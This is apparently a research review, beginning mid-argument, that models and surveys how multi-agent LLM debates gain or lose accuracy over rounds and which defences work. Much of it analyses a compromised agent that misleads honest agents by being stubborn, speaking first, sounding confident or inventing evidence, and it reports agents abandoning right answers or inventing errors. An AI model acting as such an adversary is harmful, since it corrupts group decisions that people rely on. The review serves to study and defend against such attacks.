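In the first exchange, the first group changes 12 out of 100 answers from right to wrong and corrects fewer than one. The second group changes 4 from right to wrong and corrects 6.

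Answer lock-in corresponds to a *q* near zero. With *q* = 0.02, an agent that has just switched to a wrong answer has a 15% chance of returning to the right one within the next eight exchanges. With *q* = 0.30, the chance is 94%. If *q* is exactly zero, agents that switch to a wrong answer never switch back, and accuracy falls towards zero for any *p* above zero. However, *q* isn't a recovery rate, because it also covers agents that were never right. The same is true of the correction rates that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured.

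The break-even condition explains the small loss that Li and colleagues recorded in the GLM-4.6 debates. The rate of correction was 2.6 times the rate of loss, below the 3.2 times needed to break even. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in single models that revise their own answers.

These rates describe individual answers, and a vote can be more accurate. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) points out that a vote over many separate runs may be right even when *p* exceeds *q*, because the right answers are all the same while the wrong ones vary. An adversary weakens this protection by arguing for one particular wrong answer.

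### How well constant rates fit

The two-rate model works fairly well for a single language model that revises its own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested it on eight language models and eight sets of questions. They estimated both rates from one round of revision, and the predicted accuracy closely followed the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they raised or lowered the initial accuracy, accuracy still converged to the same final level. At each step, the language model received only its latest answer. Constant rates are more plausible in that setup than in a debate, where the record grows each round.

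*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) put more pressure on the models by following each question with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", repeated nine times. For "Think again" on mathematics questions, the two-rate prediction of accuracy on the tenth answer was within 0.4 percentage points of the measured value for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under "Are you sure?", Gemini's predicted long-run accuracy was 25.8%, down from 41.4% on its first answers.

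On much harder questions, where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% accuracy, the same prompts raised its accuracy by roughly two percentage points. He et al. suspect that the model was switching answers at random. That would fit the break-even condition, because when a model has nine wrong answers for every right one, random changes can correct more answers than they spoil.

Agents did not read one another's answers in either study. *MarkovScale* (2026) also uses only two states, right and wrong, and calls this a deliberately coarse abstraction.

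Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish that agents recover. Consider two groups of 100 agents, each with 80 right at the start. In the first group, every agent has *p* = 0.18 and *q* = 0.12. In the second, 40 of the right agents never change, the other 40 each have a 30% chance of giving way in every exchange, and no wrong agent ever becomes right. After *t* exchanges, the expected accuracy of both groups is

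0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7*ᵗ*

Accuracy in both groups falls to 68% after one exchange, 54% after three and 42% after nine. In each exchange, 12% of the wrong agents in the first group switch to the right answer, while none in the second group do. No accuracy curve, including the nine-round curve of 2024, can be used to tell these groups apart.

### A participant who never updates

The two-rate model represents an adversary only indirectly, through a higher *p* or a lower *q*. Averaging models, which social scientists use to study how people influence one another, can include the adversary as a participant. In the simplest of these, the DeGroot model, each participant holds a belief between 0 and 1 and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, including its own. An adversary gives all the weight to its own belief.

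Suppose every honest agent starts with a belief of 0.9 in the right answer and the adversary's belief is fixed at 0. In each exchange, each honest agent gives the adversary a weight of 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 among the honest agents, itself included. Each exchange then multiplies the honest agents' belief by 0.8, so it falls to 0.46 after three exchanges and to 0.12 after nine.

Halving the adversary's weight slows the decline, to 0.66 after three exchanges and 0.35 after nine, but doesn't stop it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings every agent connected to it to that opinion, if all the other agents keep averaging. The agent needs no special competence or reputation.

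Friedkin and Johnsen's model adds a permanent pull towards each agent's first opinion. Suppose the honest agents now give their first opinion a weight of 0.25 and divide the remaining 0.75 as before. Their belief *b* settles where

*b* = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.8 × *b*

which gives about 0.56. Some of the improvement comes from the adversary's weight falling from 0.20 to 0.15. If it had stayed at 0.20, belief would have settled at 0.50.

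| Exchanges | Averaging only | With a pull to the first opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Long run | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The pull toward each agent's first opinion limits the damage, but belief in the correct answer still falls in every exchange, so these agents would do best not to debate at all. The same pull would make it harder for an agent whose first opinion was wrong to correct it.

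In the averaging model, persuaded agents can recover only if someone keeps defending the right answer. Suppose one honest agent never gives it up, and the others give that agent and the adversary a weight of 0.2 each. The others then settle at 0.5 whether they start at 0.9 or 0.1, so agents that the adversary had almost fully persuaded would partly recover.

Abedini and colleagues tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Groups of four to eight agents, one of them an adversary, exchanged messages for ten rounds and stated a probability for each possible answer. The fitted model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in these probabilities. When the researchers fitted it to only the first seven rounds, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

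This is good evidence that the model describes the paths of belief, but weaker evidence that agents actually average beliefs, because beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, which makes the last three easy to predict, and the prompts told agents how readily to change their minds. In groups of six where everyone read everyone else, adding an adversary led about 33% of honest agents to switch from right to wrong by round ten on questions they had got right without one. When all messages passed through the adversary, 65% switched.

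Language models seem to vary in how strongly they hold to their first opinion. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 followed both averaging models closely, while Mistral Large fitted them poorly. On average, agents gave less than 20% of the weight to their first opinion and the rest to the discussion. In the example above, the honest agents need to give their first opinion more than 20% to finish with a belief above one half.

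Opinions can also drift without an adversary. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that language models distort beliefs when they pass them on in words. When agents simply averaged beliefs, these distortions accumulated into a confident wrong consensus. A pull towards the first opinion kept the distortions small.

### When debate changes nothing on average

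*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged in groups without an adversary. In its model, an agent's belief is a tally of points for each possible answer. The agent chooses each answer with probability proportional to its points. After each round, it adds one point for every answer it reads, including its own.

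Suppose three identical agents each have four points for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, so each is right with probability 0.8. On average, 2.4 of their three answers are right. Each agent's expected share of points for the right answer after the exchange is therefore

(4 + 2.4) / (5 + 3) = 0.8

In any one debate, the share may rise to 7/8 if all three answer correctly or fall to 4/8 if none do, but over many debates the rises and falls cancel out. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. In the two-rate model, every exchange is exactly at break-even.

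The majority vote can still get worse. In this example, it is correct 89.6% of the time with the agents' first answers and 88.4% of the time after one exchange, although each agent is still right 80% of the time. All three have added the same answers to their tallies, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. The tally also gives every answer one point, regardless of whether it is right or how good the argument for it is.

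An adversary violates the theorem's condition on beliefs, so the theorem doesn't imply that extra rounds are harmless when a participant is misleading the group. Choi and colleagues didn't test an adversary, but their tally is easy to extend to include one. If one of the three agents always gives the wrong answer, the two honest agents supply only 1.6 right answers on average in the first exchange. Their expected share for the right answer falls from 0.80 to 0.70 after one exchange, 0.59 after three and 0.45 after nine. It keeps falling towards zero, but more and more slowly, because each new point matters less as the tally grows.

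Choi and colleagues' measurements only partly fit the theorem. Over five rounds, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B stayed at about 80% accuracy on medical questions, but their average accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. Their arithmetic accuracy fell only from 54.0% to 49.4%, but a single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic in the paper's main comparison, so the round-by-round figures seem to start after the first exchange and omit a large early fall. Replies that reached the 512-token limit may explain some of that fall.

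Their practical conclusion, that voting accounts for most of the benefit of debate, has stronger support. Averaged over seven tests, a vote over Qwen's first answers was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

They also tried a rule that froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, which amounts to setting *p* to zero. On formal logic, the vote after five rounds was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% in ordinary debate. So agents reached right answers that they did not keep in ordinary debate, though some were probably lucky guesses that the rule preserved. The rule is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the right answer.

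### Following the majority

In the tally, a second agent with the same opinion adds as much as the first. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) instead treats responses as evidence about the idea behind a question. An agent tries to infer that idea by multiplying the evidence together, and each response makes the ideas that fit it more likely.

Suppose an agent favours the right answer by 4 to 1 based on the question alone, and each response doubles the odds for the answer it supports. One wrong response reduces the odds to 2 to 1. Three reduce them to 1 to 2, and ten to 1 to 256. The agent treats every response as separate evidence, even if the other agents have only copied one another.

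Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, they outweigh both the question and all other responses. In a group of identical models, the chance that the favoured idea changes from one round to the next approaches zero as the group grows. They also prove that expected final accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. In the proof, having the misconception affects a model in the same way as reading an extra message that supports the wrong idea. An adversary supplies such a message in every round.

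The first two results concern very large numbers of responses, so they don't show how fast a group of three will settle. The proofs also assume that once an agent has inferred an idea, the other agents' texts have no further effect on its answer. But in an experiment with eleven prepared responses, the tested models became more likely to repeat an answer as more of the responses contained it.

In an extreme version of the model, honest agents are each right 80% of the time, independently, as in the earlier voting example, and all adopt the majority's answer after one exchange. Their average accuracy then equals the accuracy of the first vote. It rises from 80% to 89.6% with three honest agents, but falls to 64% if an adversary replaces one of them and any honest agent that errs gives the adversary's answer.

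All of this happens in the first exchange. After that, the honest agents all agree and nothing changes in later rounds, whether or not the group has an adversary. In 32% of the debates with an adversary, one honest agent had the right answer and permanently gave it up. Following the majority helps the all-honest group and harms the group with an adversary.

### Where real debates depart from the models

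If the rates *p* and *q* are constant, accuracy can't fall by more in the second exchange than in the first, because each change is the previous one multiplied by 1 − *p* − *q*. In the 2024 experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues, however, the honest GPT-3.5 agents' accuracy on MMLU fell by 9 points in the first exchange and 19 in the second, so at least one rate must have changed.

The most likely reason is that the rates depend on how many other agents agree, as GPT-4o's answers did when researchers varied the number of correct peers. Suppose two honest agents start with the right answer and debate an adversary. Each honest agent switches from right to wrong with probability 0.10 and from wrong to right with probability 0.20 when the other honest agent is right. When the other is wrong, these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.02.

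| Exchanges | Honest agents' accuracy | Both honest agents wrong | Chance that a wrong agent returns in the next exchange | Accuracy predicted with constant rates of 0.10 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 18% | 90% |
| 3 | 69% | 19% | 9% | 78% |
| 9 | 31% | 61% | 4% | 68% |

Both agents began with the right answer, so every return to it in this example is a recovery. The recovery rate falls from 18% to 4%, although neither agent's rules change, because wrong agents become less likely to have a partner who still defends the right answer. Accuracy falls by 10.0 points in the first exchange and 10.8 in the second, which constant rates could not produce. Someone who estimated the rates early in the debate would expect accuracy to level off at about 67% and would greatly underestimate the loss.

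Similar problems affect averaging with fixed weights. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) extends the standard versions with a bias that doesn't depend on the agents' first opinions and with extra weight for like-minded agents. If honest agents behave this way, an adversary has little influence on those that firmly disagree with it but gains influence over any that begin to move towards it.

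Arguments also carry information that a tally of answers or an average of beliefs can't represent. An average always lies within the range of the opinions that go into it, but *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some families of language models moved outside the range of their initial opinions. In the arithmetic example from Du and colleagues, two agents both started with wrong answers and worked out the right one after reading each other's calculations.

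Several papers extend Choi and colleagues' analysis to allow for such gains. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step in which an agent examines what it has read before it answers. If this step favours the truth, expected accuracy rises from round to round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result when agents state how confident they are and correct agents tend to be more confident. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives agents different evidence, so that each has something to learn from the others.

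An adversary can work against each of these advantages, for instance by stating a wrong answer with great confidence or inventing evidence for it. An extra exchange helps an attacked group only if the honest agents can check what they read well enough to keep *q* above the break-even level.

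## When do extra rounds help a group correct itself?

Extra rounds help most when capable agents can check one another's reasoning and at least one of them is still arguing for the right answer. Even then, most of the benefit comes in the first few rounds, and some studies find no benefit. None of the tests in this section that varied the number of rounds included an adversary, so they measure how well groups correct honest mistakes.

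### Puzzles that agents can check

The largest gains come from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, in which agents solve logic puzzles about a set of players. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. In one puzzle with four players and exactly one spy, Rachel claims that she and Violet have the same role, Violet claims that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia claims that exactly one of those two is telling the truth. The solution is that Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter, the fourth player, is the spy. An agent that doubts this can check it against the claims. If Rachel and Violet are both knights, their claims are true, as knights' claims must be, and Olivia's is false, as a knave's must be.

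Three agents first propose a role for every player. They then discuss the players one at a time, and after each discussion every agent can revise the role it gave that player.

| Players in the puzzle | Agents' accuracy before debate | Agents' accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 44.9% |

The study had no reflection control, and the agents returned to the puzzle once for each player, so extra reasoning rather than debate may account for part of the improvement. The group's vote improved even more, from 17.3% to 69.3% on the four-player puzzles, but that comparison probably overstates the benefit because the vote started well below the agents' own average and a stronger model, such as GPT-5, broke any ties at the end.

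A second pass through the whole puzzle made little difference. It raised the share of roles the group got right by about 1.9 percentage points. The standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly −1 to +5, so the test can't rule out a modest gain. But one pass through an eight-player puzzle already includes eight discussions, so the agents had many chances to change their minds before the second pass began.

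The study concludes that the models' reasoning strength and diversity matter more than how the debate is set up. The evidence for strength is good. Groups with more accurate first answers also had more accurate final answers, and a team of strong models beat a team of weak ones at every level of difficulty. Changing the order in which the agents discussed the players had no clear effect, and neither did letting the agents see one another's stated confidence.

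Diversity had a modest effect, though the comparison doesn't isolate it. The best mixed team combined Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, while the strong team without diversity had three copies of GPT-5 nano. The mixed team may have won because its other members were better at the puzzles. Larger teams also did better, but that may be because their fourth agent was the strongest model available.

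### Leaving a wrong majority

When an agent in the puzzle study entered a discussion as part of a wrong majority, it ended on the right role in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini, and only 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the majority was right, all the models ended on the right role more than 97% of the time.

So a capable agent can abandon a wrong answer even when most of the group shares it. Many of the agents had presumably never given the right role, however, so the figures aren't recovery rates. With only three roles, an agent that switches at random from a wrong one has a 50% chance of picking the right one.

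Another analysis suggests that agents need to tell good arguments from bad ones. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, rated the soundness of each argument. Agents that followed the well-rated arguments ended on the right role more than 90% of the time, while those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time in most cases. This result is partly circular, because a sound argument in a logic puzzle usually leads to the right answer.

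A good argument helps a group less if the other agents can't recognize it. On eight-player puzzles, GPT-5 mini's teammates ended up right 80% of the time when it gave a good argument, compared with 93% for teammates of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 mini's teammates included Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5 mini was arguing with weaker models.

Early disagreement also helped. Groups whose first answers had no clear majority finished about 8.5 points more accurate than otherwise similar groups. With no majority to join, an agent has more reason to consider the arguments. *CRAwDAD* (2025) found something similar with two reasoning models that debated questions about cause and effect. When they disagreed, they corrected more errors than they created.

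### How many rounds?

The clearest evidence for longer debates comes from *The Value of Variance* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026). Five different models, including Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4, debated questions about school mathematics, common misconceptions and common sense, and then voted.

| Rounds | School mathematics | Common misconceptions | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.2% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
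| 5 | 68.4% | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 73.2% | 77.2% |

Tang and colleagues' table shows that the gains shrink quickly, though they describe them as about 2 to 3 points for every five extra rounds. Going from three rounds to five added just over 4 points on each test. The next five rounds added between 1.4 and 2.1 points, less than half a point per round.

No adversary took part in these debates. The paper doesn't say so beside the table, but the five-round scores are identical to those in its main comparison, which had no attack. When one of the five agents was compromised, the scores after five rounds were only 54.9%, 58.7% and 63.2%. Tang and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds under attack, so their table is not evidence that longer debates protect a group.

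There are other reasons for caution. The table starts at three rounds, so it doesn't show how accurate a vote would have been before any debate. A score of 68.4% is surprisingly low for school mathematics, given that most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. If something in the set-up was lowering their scores, later rounds may have been making up for that instead of correcting errors of reasoning.

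Similarly, in the pilot for *When Order Matters*, accuracy had largely levelled off by round 4. In the main experiment, two weaker models and a stronger one debated for four rounds. The group was right 66.4% of the time when the stronger model spoke last and 68.8% when it spoke first, compared with 62.3% for the stronger model alone. So weaker partners can help, although some of the gain may come from the three extra chances the stronger model had to reconsider its answer.

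*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found no improvement from extra rounds. When copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated competition mathematics, accuracy drifted slightly downwards after the first rounds. When copies of another small model debated mathematics problems with images, accuracy fluctuated or levelled off. Averaged over seven text-only tests, three agents debating for two rounds scored between 0.2 points less and 1.3 points more than a vote over five independent answers, depending on the model.

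Li, Duan and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's mistakes. In another 17, the right answer appeared at some point but was missed in the final step. More rounds could in principle let those 17 groups return to the right answer, but could also give the other 65 more time to agree on a wrong one.

In *L-MAD*, accuracy declined as the number of debate rounds rose from one to five. Copies of Qwen3 8B, each with a different expert role, decided whether statements followed from articles of the Japanese Civil Code. The test sets had only about 70 to 110 questions each, so the rate of decline is uncertain, but the study includes an example of how an honest group can abandon a right answer.

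The question was whether someone who holds a pledge over land bears its management costs "unless the contract provides otherwise". The reference answer is yes, and all three agents gave it in the first round. In the second round, one agent objected that the quoted article does not mention contracts, and the other two agreed. This was accurate, and the agents had no text that could answer the objection. The prompt had also told the agents to critique earlier answers, which is likely to produce objections even when nothing is wrong.

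The successes in *L-MAD* came early in the debates. In one, a model working alone overlooked an exception in an article about people with restricted legal capacity, but in the debate the first agent to speak noticed it and the others agreed. This is an advantage over a single answer, but because the right answer was there from the first turn, it is not evidence that further rounds help. Weak models did not get even this benefit. Llama 3.1 8B was right 73.1% of the time with a vote over independent answers and 64.5% of the time when its copies debated until they agreed.

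The studies in which accuracy kept rising mixed different models, while those in which it stayed flat or fell used copies of one model. Mixing may help because copies of one model have less to add to one another's answers. But the tests also differ in their questions, prompts and number of agents. Du and colleagues also saw accuracy rise for several rounds among copies of GPT-3.5. No study here shows which feature of a group keeps later rounds above the break-even point.

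### A score that cannot fall

Some reports of improvement with more rounds depend on how the researchers measure accuracy. *WISE* (2025) uses cumulative accuracy, which counts a question as solved if the group was right in any round so far. This score can't fall as rounds are added, because a later mistake doesn't cancel an earlier success.

Suppose a group guesses at random among four options in every round. Its accuracy is 25% in each round, however long the debate lasts. Its cumulative accuracy after *t* rounds is

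1 − 0.75*ᵗ*

which gives 44% after two rounds, 76% after five and 94% after ten. The group has learned nothing, and nobody could use the 94%, because that would require knowing which round to believe.

Cumulative accuracy also doesn't reflect the damage an adversary does. If a group answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in the first round, then loses 10 of those correct answers in each of the next five rounds without recovering any, its accuracy falls to 30% but its cumulative accuracy stays at 80%. In the 17 failed debates where the right answer appeared but did not win, cumulative accuracy could count a question as solved even though the group got it wrong.

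Cumulative accuracy is useful for designing a method of choosing among rounds, because it shows how much a perfect method could gain. But to find out whether extra rounds help, researchers have to compare the answers the group would give after each round.

### Training agents to hold steady

The main purpose of the work by Tang and colleagues is a training method called uncertainty-driven policy optimization. They start from the observation that debates which end in a wrong answer tend to have more changes of answer and more disagreement. They then train the models by letting them debate and rewarding the behaviour they want. The reward for a debate has four parts:

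1. A stability score, which falls each time an agent changes its answer.
2. An agreement score, which falls with the share of pairs of agents that disagree, averaged over the rounds.
3. A score for the final vote, which is higher when the answers are unanimous and when removing one agent would not change the result.
4. A reward of 1 if the group's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

For agents that were less steady in a trial run, the method gives more weight to the first three parts and less to the fourth. It also limits how far each update can move a model from an earlier version of itself, to keep training stable.

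This reward favours resisting a wrong answer over recovering from one. With five agents and five rounds, each change of answer lowers the stability score by 0.05. An agent that keeps the right answer throughout doesn't lower the score, one that switches to a wrong answer lowers it by 0.05, and one that switches and then returns lowers it by 0.10. Returning raises the total reward only if it restores agreement or makes the final vote right. The reward has to include correctness because its other three parts would be just as high for a group that agreed on a wrong answer from the start.

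Training raised accuracy considerably, including under attack. The compromised agents introduced subtle errors into plausible reasoning, and every debate had five rounds.

| Compromised agents, out of five | Mathematics, untrained | Mathematics, trained | Misconceptions, untrained | Misconceptions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 92.3% | 71.8% | 88.7% |
| 1 | 54.9% | 79.6% | 58.7% | 82.4% |
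| 2 | 41.8% | 68.9% | 45.9% | 71.8% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 56.2% | 23.8% | 70.7% |

In mathematics, a single compromised agent lowered the trained group's score by 12.7 points and the untrained group's by 13.5. The trained group finished much higher mainly because it had started higher. On misconceptions, however, training reduced the drop from 13.1 points to 6.3.

In the last row, the trained groups were right on most questions even though three of the five agents were compromised. Three agents that kept giving the same wrong answer would have won every vote. Either the compromised agents gave different wrong answers, which let the two honest agents win with the most common answer, or they often gave the right answer themselves. Either way, they were easier to overcome than adversaries that agree on one answer and never give it up.

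Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. Results from a separate attack test on Qwen imply that untrained groups scored 69.8% in mathematics without an attack, but another table gives 65.8% for five Qwen agents. Other researchers therefore need to confirm the size of the improvement.

### When one participant argues in bad faith

The factors that help an honest group correct itself can have different effects when one participant is an adversary. For example, a group needs somebody to keep stating the right answer. *When Order Matters* includes a debate about how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small part that locks a wheel to a shaft. When asked alone, the stronger model correctly answered that they go by the shaft's diameter. In the debate, it spoke after two weaker agents that had both chosen the key's thickness, and it adopted their answer without mentioning its own. All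 three agents kept the wrong answer until the end.

The researchers then repeated the debate with an instruction that made the stronger agent less agreeable. This time it argued for the correct answer, the shaft's diameter, and both weaker agents switched to that answer in the second round and kept it. The extra rounds helped only because an agent had proposed the correct answer.

A stubborn agent is just as influential when it is wrong as when it is right. Across ten combinations of models, instructing the stronger agent to be less agreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points, but giving the weaker agents the same instruction lowered it by 2.4. An adversary is stubborn by design, and it may also gain from speaking first, since the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of initial disagreements when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. No agent in that study was trying to mislead the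 others, so how much an adversary would gain from speaking first is unknown.

Early disagreement is a less useful signal when the group includes an adversary. In an honest group, it shows that the question is still open. An adversary can create disagreement on any question, including one that all the honest agents had right, where further discussion can only do harm.

In principle, agents can better resist a misleading participant when the reasoning is checkable, because a false step in a calculation is false whoever writes it. But the agents have to check it. Nilayam and colleagues ran debates in which the adversary's errors were checkable, and Llama 3.1 70B still lost more than twice as many right answers in mathematics as it did without an adversary. On questions of fact, an agent may have nothing to check a claim against.

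Mixing models protects a group less than might be expected. Li, Duan and colleagues compared mixed groups with the best and worst single-model groups, across three debate methods and two kinds of test. The mixed group beat the best single-model group in only one of six comparisons and tied in another. It came much closer to the best group than to the worst, which is useful when nobody knows beforehand which model is best. Nilayam and colleagues found that a partner from another model family reduced the losses under attack, but that partner was also a stronger model, and a model from another family could just as well be the adversary.

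The ability to judge arguments probably matters most, and it helps with both honest and dishonest arguments. One method in *M3MAD-Bench* comes close to testing this ability by making one of two agents oppose the other, even when the other is right. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on the text-only tests was 38.2%, compared with 51.0% for the model answering alone. With Qwen2.5 14B, the loss was only 1.7 points. Li, Duan and colleagues conclude that stronger models cope better with forced opposition, but GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the five models when answering alone, lost 6.1 points.

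This evidence covers how well agents keep or find right answers, but not whether they return to right answers after abandoning them. It also leaves out the most favourable case for extra rounds, in which capable agents from several model families debate checkable problems with an adversary present. Both the 2024 nine-round experiment and the rounds test in *MADBench* used copies of a single model and questions that depend largely on facts.

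## What can be used instead of extra rounds, and how well does it work?

The simplest substitute for extra rounds is to vote before the agents read one another's answers. This prevents an adversary from persuading the other agents, but the group also loses the corrections that debate can bring. Other defences keep the debate and change how agents respond to arguments, how the program chooses the final answer, or which answers are checked. Most of these have not been tested against a participant that argues for a wrong answer.

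| Defence | Step it changes | Misleading participant in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | Final decision | Yes |
| Score the whole debate | Final decision | No |
| Weight agents by their record | Final decision | Yes |
| Refer doubtful answers to a person | Final decision | No |
| Train models to judge persuasion | First flip and lock-in | Yes, in two-party conversations |
| Protect independent drafts | First flip | No |

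### Voting on the first answers

The standard procedure already collects independent answers, so a vote on them needs no extra calls, though the vote still includes the adversary's answer. Amayuelas and colleagues ran three-round debates with an adversary, and the first vote was more accurate than the last in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the first vote was right more than twice as often.

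In honest groups, voting early is less accurate than voting after more debate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, ran debates among three different models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) on eight MMLU-Pro subjects. Over three exchanges, the vote's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0% on engineering, the largest gain, and from 81.5% to 82.3% on psychology, the smallest. On seven of the eight subjects, more than half of the gain came in the first exchange.

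Some of that gain doesn't depend on debate. When DeepSeek-R1 revised its own answers without seeing anyone else's, it scored within 2.5 points of the debating group on every subject and slightly higher on chemistry. So a group might keep much of the benefit by having each agent revise privately and then vote, which would never expose an honest agent to the adversary's text. In Li and colleagues' comparison, private revision also did nearly as well as debate once tied votes earned partial credit.

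A program can also save the first answers and compare the majority vote before the debate with the one after it. A difference between them doesn't show which vote is right. In the debates that Li and colleagues replayed, restoring the first majority would have cancelled about three corrections for every four collapses it prevented. A reliable checker that reviewed every question on which the majority changed would have prevented the collapses and kept the corrections, but it would have had to check almost a quarter of all the debates. Comparing the votes can't detect a group that was wrong from the start and stayed wrong.

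### Scoring the whole debate

A vote on the last round ignores everything the agents said earlier. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Free-MAD*, instead give every answer a running score, and the answer with the highest score wins. The program calculates it as follows:

1. Each agent's first answer earns 20 points.
2. In later rounds, an agent that keeps its answer adds 20 points to it.
3. An agent that switches takes 25 points from its old answer and adds 30 to its new one.
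4. The program halves these points after the first exchange, divides them by three after the second, and so on, because the agents have had more time to influence one another.

A switch therefore counts for more than a kept answer. The method tells agents not to follow the majority, so Cui and colleagues treat a switch as a sign that the agent has found an error. With an adversary in the group, it may only show that the adversary was persuasive. Here are the scores if two honest agents start with the right answer and give way one after the other, as in the buffer-overflow debate:

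| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 40 | 20 |
| First honest agent switches | 37.5 | 45 |
| Second honest agent switches | 29.2 | 68.3 |

If one honest agent switches to the wrong answer in the first exchange, the wrong answer leads, as it would in a vote. The score helps if the switch comes later. If both honest agents keep the right answer through the first exchange and only one switches in the second, the right answer wins by 58.3 to 46.7, although it would lose a last-round vote two to one.

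Cui and colleagues tested the scoring rule and the anti-conformity prompt separately. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of mathematics, logic and knowledge after two exchanges.

| Prompt | Vote on the last round | Score for the whole debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.7% | 69.2% |
| Anti-conformity | 62.5% | 70.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the scoring rule. Each test had only 80 questions, but the full method got about 37 more questions right out of 480 than ordinary debate did, which is probably more than chance. It's less clear why scoring helped. It may have helped by settling most of the ties that can occur when four agents vote. The groups also combined a small Qwen model with a much larger one, so scoring may have helped because it rewards answers that weak agents adopt from strong ones. None of the four versions used a vote on the agents' first answers,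 so the results don't show whether scoring beats that simpler rule.

The prompt targets the first flip. It warns that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers, but Amayuelas and colleagues found this warning insufficient by itself. The prompt also tells each agent to name the specific errors in the others' reasoning, ignore what the majority thinks, and keep its own answer if it can't tell whether the others are right. That last instruction protects a wrong answer the agent adopted a round earlier as much as it protects a right one.

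Telling agents to look for errors can also lead them to report errors that don't exist. In one example, the agents had to decode "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG" by shifting each letter back three places. An agent with the anti-conformity prompt rejected another agent's correct decoding, "ENCRYPTED WORD", and insisted that the second word also meant "ENCRYPTED". Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt can make agents stubborn on fairly simple tasks and reduce their accuracy.

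They also report that the method withstands attacks, but the attack they tested only blocked incoming messages for half of the agents. Accuracy fell by up to 20% under a last-round vote but held up under the scoring method. No agent argued for a wrong answer, so this is evidence about lost messages, not persuasion.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that debates went up to 22% better on reasoning tasks when the agent with the correct view spoke last. Since nobody knows in advance which agent that is, their method gives the last turn to the agent whose answers agree best with the others'. An adversary that has already persuaded the others would score well on this measure.

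An agent's record on earlier questions is harder to fake within one debate. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, weight each agent's contribution by a credibility score learned from its past contributions. They report that this reduced adversaries' influence even when adversaries were the majority. The defence needs a series of questions and some way to judge past contributions, so it offers little protection on the first question. An adversary could also answer honestly for a while to build credibility, then mislead the group on an important question.

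### Referring doubtful answers to a person

Many debate programs stop as soon as the agents agree. This saves model calls, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct once the agents have read one another's answers. *HCP-MAD* (2026) stops early when different models agree. If they don't, two agents debate, and any remaining disagreement goes to a weighted vote that includes independent observers.

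In Wang and colleagues' study, three models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. By the end of the third exchange, 469 of these debates (23.9%) had reached a wrong consensus. The share ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law. The models also reached a wrong consensus on another 117 questions, where they had agreed on a wrong answer from the start.

Their remedy, which they call Conformal Social Choice, leaves the debate unchanged and decides afterwards whether to act on its result. It works like this:

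1. Each agent states a probability for every possible answer, and the program averages the three agents' probabilities.
2. The program does the same for a set of calibration questions whose right answers are known. For each one, it records a score of 1 minus the average probability of the right answer, so a high score means that the group gave the right answer little credence.
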